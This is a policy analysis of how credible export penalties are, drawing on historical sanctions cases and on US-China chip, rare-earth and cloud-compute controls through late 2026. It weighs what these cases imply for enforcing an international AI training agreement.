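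In the early 1980s, the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian state-owned firm Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union advanced computer-controlled milling equipment. A Leningrad shipyard used it to make quieter propellers, and NATO found submarines fitted with them much harder to track. Toshiba Machine had previously turned the buyers down, but it changed its mind partly because it learned that French firms were selling them similar equipment in violation of CoCom rules. The French sales went unpunished, and France later defended them on the grounds that the machines were only "slightly above" the limits and that CoCom did not work very well.

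The affair became public in 1987, and in June the Senate voted 92–5 to ban all imports from Toshiba and Kongsberg for at least two years. Toshiba was a leading maker of memory chips, which were in short supply, and American computer and electronics companies used its components in their products. These companies and Toshiba's American subsidiaries lobbied Congress against the ban.

The law that Congress finally passed in 1988 banned imports for three years only from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm. Toshiba itself lost US government contracts for the same period, with exceptions for spare parts, existing contracts and important military needs. American consumers could still buy its computers, and American manufacturers could still buy its chips. Because CoCom was informal, the size of the penalty was decided only after the offence, when the companies that would lose money from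 it already knew they would.

In this case the enforcer was the customer, so the shortage of chips made the penalty more expensive for it instead of cheaper.

The milder penalty may also have been fairer. Toshiba Machine was a separate company in which Toshiba held about half the shares, and the senators' proposal would have punished many employees who had nothing to do with the sale. Washington also needed good relations with Japan. The threat had already had some effect before Congress weakened the penalty. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, Japanese courts convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its employees, and Japan increased its penalties for illegal exports. These changes left less for a harsher American law to achieve by 1988.

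Allied governments were less cooperative when Washington tried to make their firms bear the cost of an American policy. During the dispute over Poland in the early 1980s, the United States forbade European companies to supply equipment that used American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their firms to fulfil the contracts anyway. Lind and Mastanduno quote Margaret Thatcher, Britain's prime minister, as saying "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." Reagan was exempting American farmers from the same dispute, which probably added to the resentment. The Soviet Union was a small trading partner for these countries, and the whole Warsaw Pact accounted for at most 10 percent of their trade. CoCom's members quarrelled even with so little trade at stake, so a coalition that had to give up trade with a major customer could expect worse disputes.

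### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Members had to ban CFC imports from countries outside the treaty starting in 1990, and CFC exports to those countries starting in 1993. The ban later extended to some products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A country outside the treaty could avoid these restrictions if it showed that it kept to the limits.

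The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the threat of a trade ban was credible, even though such bans usually hurt both sides, because carrying it out would have served the members' own interests. Without the ban, production of CFCs would have moved to countries outside the treaty, a process called leakage. Members would have shut their own factories, bought the goods from abroad and lost much of the benefit to the ozone layer. Once enough countries had joined, each member was better off enforcing the ban than not enforcing it.

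A simplified example shows why numbers matter. Suppose there are a hundred identical countries, and each gains 1 from trade with each of the others. Phasing out CFCs costs a country 40. A ban on trade with outsiders saves each member 30 by preventing leakage.

With 60 members, the ban costs each member 40 in lost trade with the 40 outsiders and saves it only 30, so the members will not carry it out. With 71 members, the loss falls to 29 and they will. An outsider then loses 71 by staying out, but only 68 by joining: 40 for the phase-out and 28 in lost trade with the remaining outsiders. It therefore joins, which gives the next country a stronger reason to do the same. Eventually every country is a member and there is no one left to ban trade with. Below the threshold, the same treaty's threat would not be credible and would do little to attract members.

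The real treaty avoided a weak start by taking effect only after countries responsible for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. The restrictions covered a narrow range of goods, so members risked much less than the example suggests. The rules also protected members' chemical companies, which had to develop substitutes, from cheap CFCs made elsewhere. This gave a powerful industry a reason to support enforcement, whereas the Glenn Amendment had turned wheat farmers against it.

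South Korea, which exported cars and electronics and produced its own CFCs, joined in 1992, and the trade restrictions seem to have been one reason. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and world production of CFCs fell almost to zero.

Money and self-interest may explain more of this than the threat does. Eaton and Engers cite the CFC agreement as a treaty that combines penalties with rewards. From the early 1990s, a fund paid for by rich members covered developing countries' costs of switching, and China and India joined only after the others had agreed to create it. Rich countries needed little persuading. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The United States would have gained even by acting alone. Barrett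 does not consider the trade ban sufficient by itself, but the threat of a ban is more credible when reluctant countries can use someone else's money to comply and avoid it.

The ban was also aimed at countries that stayed out, and members were gentler with one that joined and then broke the rules. Russia announced in 1995 that it would miss the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. The other members restricted its CFC exports, and foreign donors paid to close its factories, which shut in 2000. This was probably sensible, since Russia's difficulty was largely a lack of money. The protocol's success is therefore better evidence about how to get countries to join than about how to punish a powerful member that cheats.

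### What made penalties last

Making a penalty start automatically did little to preserve it. Clinton had to impose the Glenn sanctions, but Congress could remove them by an ordinary vote, and began to do so within weeks. Three governments freely chose to trigger snapback, but reversing it would have required the consent of Britain, France and the United States. How hard a penalty is to stop matters more, as does whether the people it hurts can stop it. Europe's sanctions on Russia were easy to stop and lasted anyway, so a government with enough at stake can keep up a penalty without making it hard to stop.

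American wheat farmers helped undo two of the penalties. They were few, but they knew what they stood to lose and had senators who listened, while the benefit of discouraging invasions or nuclear tests was spread over everyone and hard to see. Compensation did not solve this problem in 1980, even though it apparently covered the farmers' immediate losses. To keep a costly penalty in place, a government would probably need to have compensation ready before the penalty begins, as the auditors recommended for any future grain embargo. Letting some domestic firms profit from enforcement, as happened under the Montreal Protocol, was a better solution.

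Exemptions helped most when governments wrote them in at the start. Europe's exemption for pipeline oil kept the support of Hungary and its neighbours without looking like a retreat. The Glenn Amendment exempted food but, by oversight, not the credit that paid for it, so Congress had to correct this in public, and the wheat exemption led to others. Broad exemptions also weaken the penalty, because the trade that an enforcer most wants to keep is often the trade the target would most miss. This would be a particular problem with AI chips, because the penalty covers one product and an exemption would leave little else to withhold.

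Six cases chosen because their outcomes are well known cannot firmly establish any of this. The two cases in each pair differ in several ways. Snapback was harder to reverse than the Glenn sanctions and also did much less harm to the enforcers, and either difference could explain why it held. In none of the six cases did an automatic penalty survive when it badly hurt the enforcer. In every case except Montreal, enforcement began only after the target had done what the enforcer wanted to prevent, so the selection effect applies here too.

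| Case | Rule or demand | Penalty | Cost to the enforcer, and who paid | What became of the penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain embargo, 1980–81 | Objection to the invasion of Afghanistan | Suspension of most grain sales | Hundreds of millions of dollars, mainly from taxpayers; lower prices for farmers at first | Lifted after 16 months | Soviet troops stayed |
| EU sanctions on Russia, from 2022 | End the war in Ukraine | Frozen assets; bans on trade and finance | High energy prices for households and industry; large public subsidies | Renewed repeatedly, with energy exemptions and delays | Russia did not withdraw |
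| Glenn Amendment, 1998 | No nuclear tests | Mandatory cuts in aid, credit and arms sales | Threatened wheat sales; wider business interests in India | First exemption after 45 days; mostly waivable within months | India and Pakistan kept their weapons |
| Iran snapback, 2025 | Keep to the limits of the 2015 deal | Return of UN sanctions | Little, because most European trade had already ended | Took effect; Russia and China dispute it and ended the monitoring | Iran did not return to compliance |
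| Toshiba and Kongsberg, 1987–88 | No sales of listed technology to the Soviet bloc | Proposed ban on all imports from both firms | Loss of scarce components for American manufacturers | Narrowed to subsidiaries and government contracts | Japan tightened its controls; the Soviet Union kept the machines |
| Montreal Protocol, from 1987 | Join the treaty and phase out CFCs | Ban on trade in CFCs with non-members | Small, and some chemical firms gained | Rarely needed | Every UN member joined |

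## Chip and mineral controls from 2018 to 2026

Since 2018 the United States and China have repeatedly cut each other off from chips, machines and minerals. None of these cutoffs enforced an AI safety rule, but they involved the chokepoints an AI agreement would rely on and the two countries it would most need to bind. They also show how much harm each government accepted before changing course. The episodes are not independent, because both governments learned along the way and several of the measures were retaliation for earlier ones.

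### ZTE and Huawei

The earliest case is also the closest to enforcing an agreement. ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, admitted in 2017 that it had illegally sold American technology to Iran. It paid a fine and agreed that the US Commerce Department could ban it from buying American goods if it broke the settlement. In April 2018 the department concluded that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible, and imposed the ban. An alert by the law firm Wiley, *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018), notes that the ban covered even common electronic parts and threatened to put ZTE out of business. ZTE stopped its main operations within a month.

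The ban did little harm to the American economy. ZTE had bought about $2.3 billion of goods from American suppliers in 2017, so three months without its orders cost them roughly $600 million in sales. A few firms suffered much more. Acacia Communications, which made optical components, had earned 30 percent of its revenue from ZTE and lost over a third of its market value in a day.

In May President Donald Trump announced that he was working with China's president, Xi Jinping, to get ZTE back into business, and said too many jobs in China had been lost. A day later he linked the case to a wider trade deal. The US and ZTE settled in June, over strong objections in Congress (Phelps, 2018, *White House strikes deal with Chinese company ZTE, despite lawmaker objections*). The Commerce Department lifted the ban in July, after ZTE had paid a $1 billion penalty and put another $400 million in escrow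 (Commerce Department, 2018). ZTE also had to replace its board and senior executives. The deal left a dormant ten-year ban that the department could activate after a new offence (Crews, 2018, *Commerce Department, ZTE Agree to $1.4B Settlement to Pause Ban*). Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, said, "We still retain the power to shut them down again" (Fortune, 2018, *China's ZTE to Pay $1.4 Billion U.S. Fine*).

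These terms resemble the settlements that survive renegotiation in Farrell and Maskin's theory, because the violator had to accept worse terms than the old rules and the enforcer gained from the difference. The $1 billion penalty exceeded the sales that American suppliers lost, although the money went to the Treasury, not the suppliers. Harm to the United States is therefore a poor explanation for why the ban ended so soon. Trump seems to have lifted it because he wanted other things from Beijing. A compute cutoff could end the same way if the enforcer's leader cared more about a trade deal than about the AI rule.

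A year later the department put a much larger Chinese company, Huawei, on the Entity List, which names foreign firms that American companies need a licence to supply. Huawei had spent about $11 billion with American suppliers in 2018. Within days, officials issued a temporary licence for some of this trade, mainly so rural American phone companies could keep their Huawei networks running. They renewed it repeatedly until August 2020. American chipmakers also found they could legally ship Huawei many of the products they made abroad.

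Washington tightened the rules in May 2020, when it barred foreign factories from using American equipment to make chips Huawei had designed. In August it extended the ban to nearly all chips for Huawei. TSMC, which had earned about 14 percent of its 2019 revenue from Huawei, stopped deliveries in September. Other customers wanted the capacity, and TSMC's revenue still grew by more than 18 percent in 2021. Huawei's revenue fell by 29 percent that year, partly because it had sold one of its phone businesses.

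Even the tighter rules had exceptions. Between November 2020 and April 2021 the Commerce Department approved licences worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers, although a licence does not always lead to a sale. Washington started with a lenient ban and tightened it after dealing with the worst effects at home and finding a rule under which a Taiwanese company would lose much of the business. The delay made the ban easier to sustain, but Huawei used the time to stockpile chips. A 16-month delay would be even more useful to a target that was training a forbidden model.

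### The controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the United States extended its chip controls from individual companies to all of China. New rules barred sales to China of the most powerful AI chips, then Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of equipment for making advanced chips. They also barred Americans from helping Chinese factories produce such chips.

Among American equipment makers, Applied Materials forecast that the rules would cost it up to $2.5 billion in sales over the next financial year, and Lam Research forecast a loss of $2 billion to $2.5 billion in 2023. But Chinese factories bought many older machines that the rules still allowed, partly because they feared further restrictions. China's share of Lam's revenue rose from 26 percent in the year to June 2023 to 42 percent in the following year. Fear of a wider cutoff had temporarily increased the enforcer's sales, so anyone measuring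 the economic harm to the United States in those years would have found very little.

Nvidia designed weaker chips for China that stayed within the limits. Washington tightened the limits in October 2023, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20. The Netherlands and Japan added their own controls on chip-making machines. The Dutch government had already been blocking ASML from shipping its extreme ultraviolet machines to China since 2019, and it still does.

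In December 2024 the United States also banned sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. The next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use these metals in chips, night-vision equipment and ammunition. The United States kept the memory ban. American firms could get at least some of the metals from other countries, so this retaliation was much weaker than China's retaliation in 2025.

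### The H20 and the magnets

In April 2025, after Trump sharply raised tariffs on Chinese goods, China began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Within a week, the Commerce Department told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China, which in practice stopped the sales.

Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of H20 stock and purchase commitments, about a tenth of its revenue for that quarter, and left another $2.5 billion of orders unshipped. The write-off was so large because Nvidia had built the H20 for China, and most customers elsewhere could buy something better. Nvidia later sold $650 million worth of H20s to one customer outside China. Even in a shortage, a chip designed to comply with export limits on the target may be nearly worthless after a cutoff. If an enforcer lets its firms develop such products, its threat becomes more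 expensive to carry out.

China lost far less from its own measure. In May its magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. China earned $3.4 billion a year from rare earths and magnets, so if all of that income fell by the same proportion, it was losing roughly $200 million a month. Meanwhile, car factories abroad were running out of parts.

Washington tried to increase the pressure in late May by stopping American companies from selling chip-design software to China. In June the two governments agreed that China would speed up its rare-earth licences, and in early July Washington lifted the software ban. A few days later Nvidia announced that American officials had promised to let it sell the H20 again. John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on China, demanded an explanation. He argued that the chip had played "a significant role" in the rise of Chinese AI companies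 such as DeepSeek, according to Wccftech.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the H20 was part of the deal on magnets. But he also argued that selling China a second-rate chip would keep its developers dependent on American technology. The first explanation implies that retaliation had made the ban too painful to continue, and the second that the government had changed its mind about whether the ban was useful. Both may be true, but an official who had given in to pressure would have good reason to offer the second.

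In August the government added a condition that Nvidia and its American rival AMD give it 15 percent of their revenue from the licensed chips. This gave the government a new reason not to impose a cutoff, because it would lose that income. By contrast, the enforcer would lose the deposit described earlier in this report if it failed to act.

H20 sales hardly recovered after Washington allowed them again. By then, Beijing no longer wanted Chinese companies to depend on the chip. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in it and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter when the ban began.

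### The affiliates rule, Nexperia and the truce

The next round began on 30 September 2025, when the Commerce Department published a rule that extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by firms on it. This affected thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. On 9 October China announced much broader rare-earth controls, which covered five more elements. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) explains that they also applied to goods that foreign companies made abroad with Chinese rare earths. The United States had long used similar rules for chips. Trump threatened an additional tariff of 100 percent.

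The two presidents met in South Korea at the end of October, and in November both governments suspended their new measures for a year. The affiliates rule had been in force for about six weeks. Most of the new Chinese controls had not yet taken effect, so Beijing had gained a concession mainly by threatening a cutoff. The threat was credible because factories abroad had already run short of magnets that spring, and China had shown it would accept the lost export income. A study that covers only imposed sanctions would miss this case.

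China gave up the part of its threat that would have affected most of the world's manufacturers. It kept the licensing system it had introduced in April, which had already worked and covers the elements most important for high-performance magnets.

The governments suspended these measures instead of repealing them, so the measures return by default when the suspensions end. The American suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moves the date to 10 January 2027, and China chose the same date for its October controls, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (王, 2026) reports that China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports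 to the United States stays suspended until 27 January. These are automatic penalties in the sense used earlier, since officials on both sides have to act to stop them. So far they have, but they extended the truce by only two months, which kept up the threat that controls would soon return while they negotiated.

China's success hurts it later, because it led the American government to prepare for the next threat, as Clayton and colleagues' theory predicts. In July 2025 the US Defense Department bought a stake in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years at nearly twice the market level.

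The dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker, shows how quickly two sides can hurt each other when each controls one stage of production. Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in large numbers, and had sales of about $2 billion a year. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, was on the Entity List, so the affiliates rule would have restricted Nexperia too. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take control of the company's major decisions. It said it feared losing technology and production to China, and denied acting on Washington's behalf.

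On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packaged about 70 percent of the company's chips. Late that month Nexperia's European side stopped sending silicon wafers to the plant. Honda, which had no part in the dispute, halted a factory in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada. It later estimated that the shortage would reduce its yearly profit by 150 billion yen (about $1 billion), an amount equal to half of Nexperia's annual sales.

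China began to exempt some exports in early November, after the meeting in South Korea. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it, while a court fight over control of the company continued. The government had acted to secure Europe's supply of chips, but its order led to the shortage it wanted to prevent. The government may have misjudged how China would respond rather than lost the will to enforce its order. But the Netherlands also belongs to the coalition that controls advanced lithography, and it has now experienced Chinese retaliation first-hand.

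### The H200: approved but mostly undelivered

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is far better than the H20 and at least as powerful as any chip the 2022 rules originally barred. The decision followed a summit with Xi and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. The chips have to travel from Taiwan to China through the United States, which collects a 25 percent tariff on them.

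Under the Commerce Department's rule of January 2026, an exporter must also show that the sale won't reduce the production capacity available to American customers, that the buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent American laboratory has tested the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). The first condition reflects the shortage, during which American and Chinese buyers competed for the output of the same factories. The American buyers stood to gain from a cutoff, so chip exports had opponents as well as supporters inside the industry.

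A House committee objected to the policy, voting 42–2 for a bill that would let Congress block chip exports and would ban sales of Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips, for two years, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). Meanwhile, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

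In November 2026 the same House committee released the licensing records. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that companies applied to ship more than 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and that the department approved 879,000. These were H200s and a similar AMD chip. About 31 percent of the approved chips were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which the Pentagon lists as supporting China's military.

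Few of the licensed H200s reached Chinese data centres. In July, Kessler told Congress that there had been "very few" shipments. This time the delay was mostly Beijing's doing. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, two people told Reuters, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them.

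Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, about 2 percent of its total revenue of $115.8 billion. Even at $20,000 a chip, that would pay for only 120,000 chips, too few to account for the stockpile. Nvidia must have booked most of the sales in other quarters or not yet booked them, or the stockpile is smaller than the two people believed.

On 17 November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no plans to resume. It gave no reason. Huang had resigned the week before over a personal scandal. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* notes that the scandal brought closer scrutiny of the company's business in China. Harvey Jones, its new chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI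 Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The company may have decided that 2 percent of its revenue wasn't worth a fight with Congress. If so, it did the opposite of what Bapat and Kwon's market-share paradox predicts for a dominant supplier, though the sales were easier to give up because Beijing was already obstructing them.

China's refusal to import most H200 chips matters more for an AI agreement than Washington's policy reversals. Chinese companies wanted the H200, but their government blocked most imports to protect demand for Chinese chips. An enforcer can't threaten to withhold what the target has already decided not to buy. If the United States had hoped to regain leverage by making China dependent on the H200 again, it had made little progress after a year.

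### What American firms lost

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York study by Matteo Crosignani and colleagues, provides the broadest measurement of American suppliers' losses from export controls. It compares the share prices of American companies whose Chinese customers had become subject to the controls with those of similar companies around the announcements. The affected suppliers lost 2.5 percent of their market value, or $857 million each on average and about $130 billion in total. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell.

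The suppliers often stopped selling to other Chinese customers too, including some that the controls did not cover. The researchers found no sign that the suppliers replaced this business with new customers in the United States or allied countries. A cutoff may hurt the enforcer's firms more than its legal scope suggests, because companies also give up sales that are still legal.

The $130 billion is a change in what investors thought the companies were worth. It should include the profits investors expected the companies to lose over many years, so it is not an annual cost. Most of the controls in the study predate the present shortage of AI chips. Suppliers of ordinary components in 2019 could not replace a large Chinese customer as easily as Nvidia can in 2026.

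According to Nvidia's accounts, China, including Hong Kong, provided 26 percent of its revenue in the financial year before the October 2022 controls and 13 percent in the year to January 2025. Its Chinese revenue still rose from $7.1 billion to $17.1 billion over that time because the whole company grew so fast. Huang estimated in August 2025 that Nvidia could sell about $50 billion a year in China if it could offer competitive products there. But he was lobbying for permission to sell them, and Nvidia already sells everything it can make, so it would have to take many of those chips from other customers. The actual loss is probably well below $50 billion a year, though still in the billions.

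Nvidia can also still legally export weaker chips. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of its RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which fall within the export limits, for over $35 billion at list prices. If Nvidia delivers them, they will bring in far more than the licensed H200s did. An enforcer can reduce the harm to itself by allowing weaker chips, but a target that buys millions of them also gains a lot of computing power.

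### Smuggling and substitution

Some restricted chips still reach China. The Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says that traders have allegedly used Malaysia and Singapore as grey markets. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), Washington began requiring licences in November 2026 for chips sent to those two countries and three others, under a rule that also covers remote access to chips.

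Prices are better evidence of whether smuggling makes up for the controls. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, a person familiar with the market told Reuters. Servers with the newer Blackwell chips, which remain banned, cost more than 20 million yuan. If smugglers could bring in as many chips as Chinese companies wanted, prices would not have risen so far. Beijing's own import restrictions and the worldwide shortage also push prices up, so the increase isn't due to American controls alone. Still, the prices show that a determined buyer can get some banned chips but would have to pay heavily for enough to train a frontier model.

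Estimates of how far Chinese chips have replaced American ones depend on whether they measure market share or production. Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. Market share can overstate substitution, because a Chinese company's share rises when its foreign competitors have to leave, even if it makes no more chips than before. Substitution looks much smaller in Epoch AI's production figures, which put Huawei far behind Nvidia.

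Domestic chips have also replaced foreign ones more for some uses than for others. The Information reported in July 2026 that Chinese officials wanted companies to use domestic processors for running AI models, and would let them buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. Chinese officials therefore seem to think that foreign chips are hardest to replace in training. This gives an enforcer more leverage than one would guess from overall market share, because most proposed agreements would limit training.

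Chatham House's objection is more basic: chips matter less than they did because developers keep finding ways to get more out of each one. Its main example is DeepSeek, which produced a highly competitive model at a much lower cost than its American rivals. Chatham House accepts that the controls limited Chinese companies' computing power. American companies can use the same methods with more chips, so efficiency alone won't close the gap in a race. Efficiency is a greater problem for a safety agreement, because if a dangerous model takes less computing power to train each year, a target cut off from new chips may eventually be able to train one on the chips it already owns.

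### Retreats or bargains

One reading of this record is that a threat fails when carrying it out also hurts the enforcer. Washington gave up the ZTE ban, the software ban, the H20 ban and the affiliates rule within about three months each, and then approved the sale of a much better chip. The Dutch government dropped its order on Nexperia in less than two months. A Chinese official planning for an American cutoff could reasonably expect it to end within a few months.

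The opposing reading rests on the limits that lasted. China has never been able to buy an extreme ultraviolet machine, and the ban on the most advanced chips has survived a change of president, intense lobbying by the world's most valuable chip company and the worst rare-earth shortage in years. On this view, Washington reversed other controls either in exchange for fines, a share of revenue or access to minerals, or because officials thought selling older chips served American interests better.

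| Measure | Main cost to the side that imposed it | How long it held |
|---|---|---|
| ZTE ban, 2018 | About $600 million in lost sales, less than the fine | 3 months |
| Huawei restrictions, from 2019 | Billions of dollars in sales, reduced by licences | Still in force; tightened in 2020 |
| Advanced chips and machines, from 2022 | Billions of dollars in sales | Still in force for the newest chips; relaxed for the H200 |
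| Chinese rare-earth licences, from April 2025 | Roughly $200 million a month at the worst point | Still in force |
| H20 ban, 2025 | $4.5 billion write-off; magnet shortage | 3 months |
| Chip-design software ban, 2025 | Lost software sales | 5 weeks |
| Affiliates rule, 2025 | Threat of much wider mineral controls | 6 weeks, then suspended |
| Wider Chinese rare-earth controls, October 2025 | Threat of a 100 percent tariff | Suspended within about a month |
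| Dutch order on Nexperia, 2025 | Shortage of chips for carmakers | 7 weeks |

Chinese retaliation is a better explanation than lost sales for why some measures lasted and others didn't. The 2022 controls are still in place, though they have cost American companies far more than the ZTE or software bans did. Washington made concessions within weeks when China withheld or threatened to withhold minerals that factories could not do without, but made none when China banned gallium and germanium exports in 2024, which hurt less. Retaliation doesn't explain the ZTE case, since China hardly retaliated and Trump ended the ban for the sake of a wider deal.

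A concession can also be both a bargain and a retreat. A government that trades a chip ban for magnets has made a bargain, but it needed the magnets because the other side had cut them off. The events of 2025 roughly fit Eaton and Engers's model, in which a threat is weaker, but not useless, if carrying it out would hurt the country that made it. The United States kept the ban on its newest chips but gave up the H20 ban and the affiliates rule, which were recent and seemed to matter less to it.

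Even that ban is a weaker model for a safety rule than it looks, because Washington has defended a lead over China rather than a fixed limit. It now lets China buy the H200 while US companies are receiving Nvidia's Rubin chips, which are two generations newer. The most powerful chip China may buy has improved as the best chips have improved. A safety agreement with an absolute cap on training would need a limit that did not rise as chips improved.

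The reversals also matter because a short cutoff does little to a target that keeps its existing data centres. At the recent pace of growth, a state that received no new chips for three months would have about a fifth less computing power than otherwise, and it could make up part of that by buying more afterwards. ZTE, by contrast, nearly collapsed in that time because it needed a constant supply of parts for the equipment it sold. A government that wanted a forbidden model badly enough to break a treaty could easily accept a few months' delay in getting new chips. To deter it, the enforcer would have to convince it that the cutoff would last for years, but the only American restrictions on China that have lasted that long are ones that China can't end by complying.

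## Cutting off cloud computing

Cloud access is the only supply an enforcer can cut off today that would stop a forbidden training run before it finished. A company that rents its computing power can lose all of it within minutes if the provider suspends its account, whereas a state that owns its data centres can keep training for months after chip deliveries stop.

### How renting changes the threat

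Suppose a laboratory needs 100 days on rented chips to train a forbidden model, and an inspector reports it on day 30. If the cloud provider suspends the account that day, the run stops 70 days short. The laboratory could resume elsewhere from saved copies of the partly trained model, but it would first have to find another provider with tens of thousands of idle chips, which few have during a shortage. If the only copies are in the suspended account, it would have to start again.

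The provider can also restore service almost as soon as the inspector clears the target, which suits a penalty meant to end with compliance. A chip buyer that returns to compliance may have to wait months for factories to fill its order. In a shortage, though, the provider can restore service quickly only if it keeps the suspended chips idle, and it then loses the rent for as long as the suspension lasts. If it rents them to somebody else, it loses hardly any revenue, but the cutoff becomes slow to reverse because no chips are available when the target complies.

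A cloud cutoff is easier to limit than a chip embargo. The provider could suspend one laboratory and keep serving the rest of the country. It could also deny a customer clusters large enough for frontier training while keeping the customer's existing applications online. A chip seller can't do this because it doesn't control chips after delivery, and chips sold to a hospital may end up in a training run. A cloud provider could also withdraw a tenth of the laboratory's capacity at first and more each week, increasing the pressure while the laboratory could still stop.

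When a cloud provider cuts off a customer for breaking the rules, its largest losses may come from customers who have done nothing wrong. Customers can't stockpile rented computing time as chip buyers can stockpile chips, so they can protect themselves from a cutoff only by keeping a second provider or moving to one they consider safer. Each cutoff gives every other customer a reason to do so, including customers far larger than the one cut off.

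### The rule of November 2026

Until recently, American law did not treat rented computing power as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, took this position in 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that couldn't legally buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them in Malaysia or Thailand. In May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they needed licences to supply Chinese-owned companies abroad, but it did not require legitimate data centres to stop serving customers.

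Rented compute had become a large part of China's supply. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from overseas data centres by the end of 2027 and another 7 percent from smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Nobody knows how much China rents now. The post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates it at the equivalent of 670,000 to 9 million Nvidia H100 chips, with the low end more likely.

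On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department released a rule to restrict this trade, which took effect on publication on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out two new licence requirements. A seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that the seller knows will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A seller also needs a licence to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company.

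"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster. About 760 H100s provide that much, which is less than a hundredth of the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia. Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between connected sites, because the rule adds the sites together. The rule also covers a data centre that takes on Chinese customers after receiving its chips.

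Data centres that already served Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rest of the rule had no such delay. An operator that carries on without a licence will "face future export restrictions". American officials can threaten the operator's next delivery of chips, though they can't suspend an account in a Malaysian data centre. The threat should work best on operators that plan to expand. One that already has all the chips it wants could keep its Chinese customers and accept the restrictions.

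Under the rule, Chinese companies can still use foreign data centres for the systems that recommend videos and products. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) reports that they can also rent capacity in data centres inside the United States. An enforcer would gain leverage if Chinese customers moved there, since American authorities could then order a suspension directly. But Chinese companies can see this too, and may prefer to rely on domestic chips.

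American firms probably lose little while other buyers are waiting for the same chips. Malaysia has more to lose. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35 percent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, or about US$30 billion, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). A former manager of a data-centre project there told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity under contract in South-east Asia "may not happen". This estimate comes from one anonymous source, but a property consultant in Johor, where most of the country's data centres are being built, also expected projects that depend on Chinese customers to have trouble raising money. The rule puts pressure on governments as well as operators, because it threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

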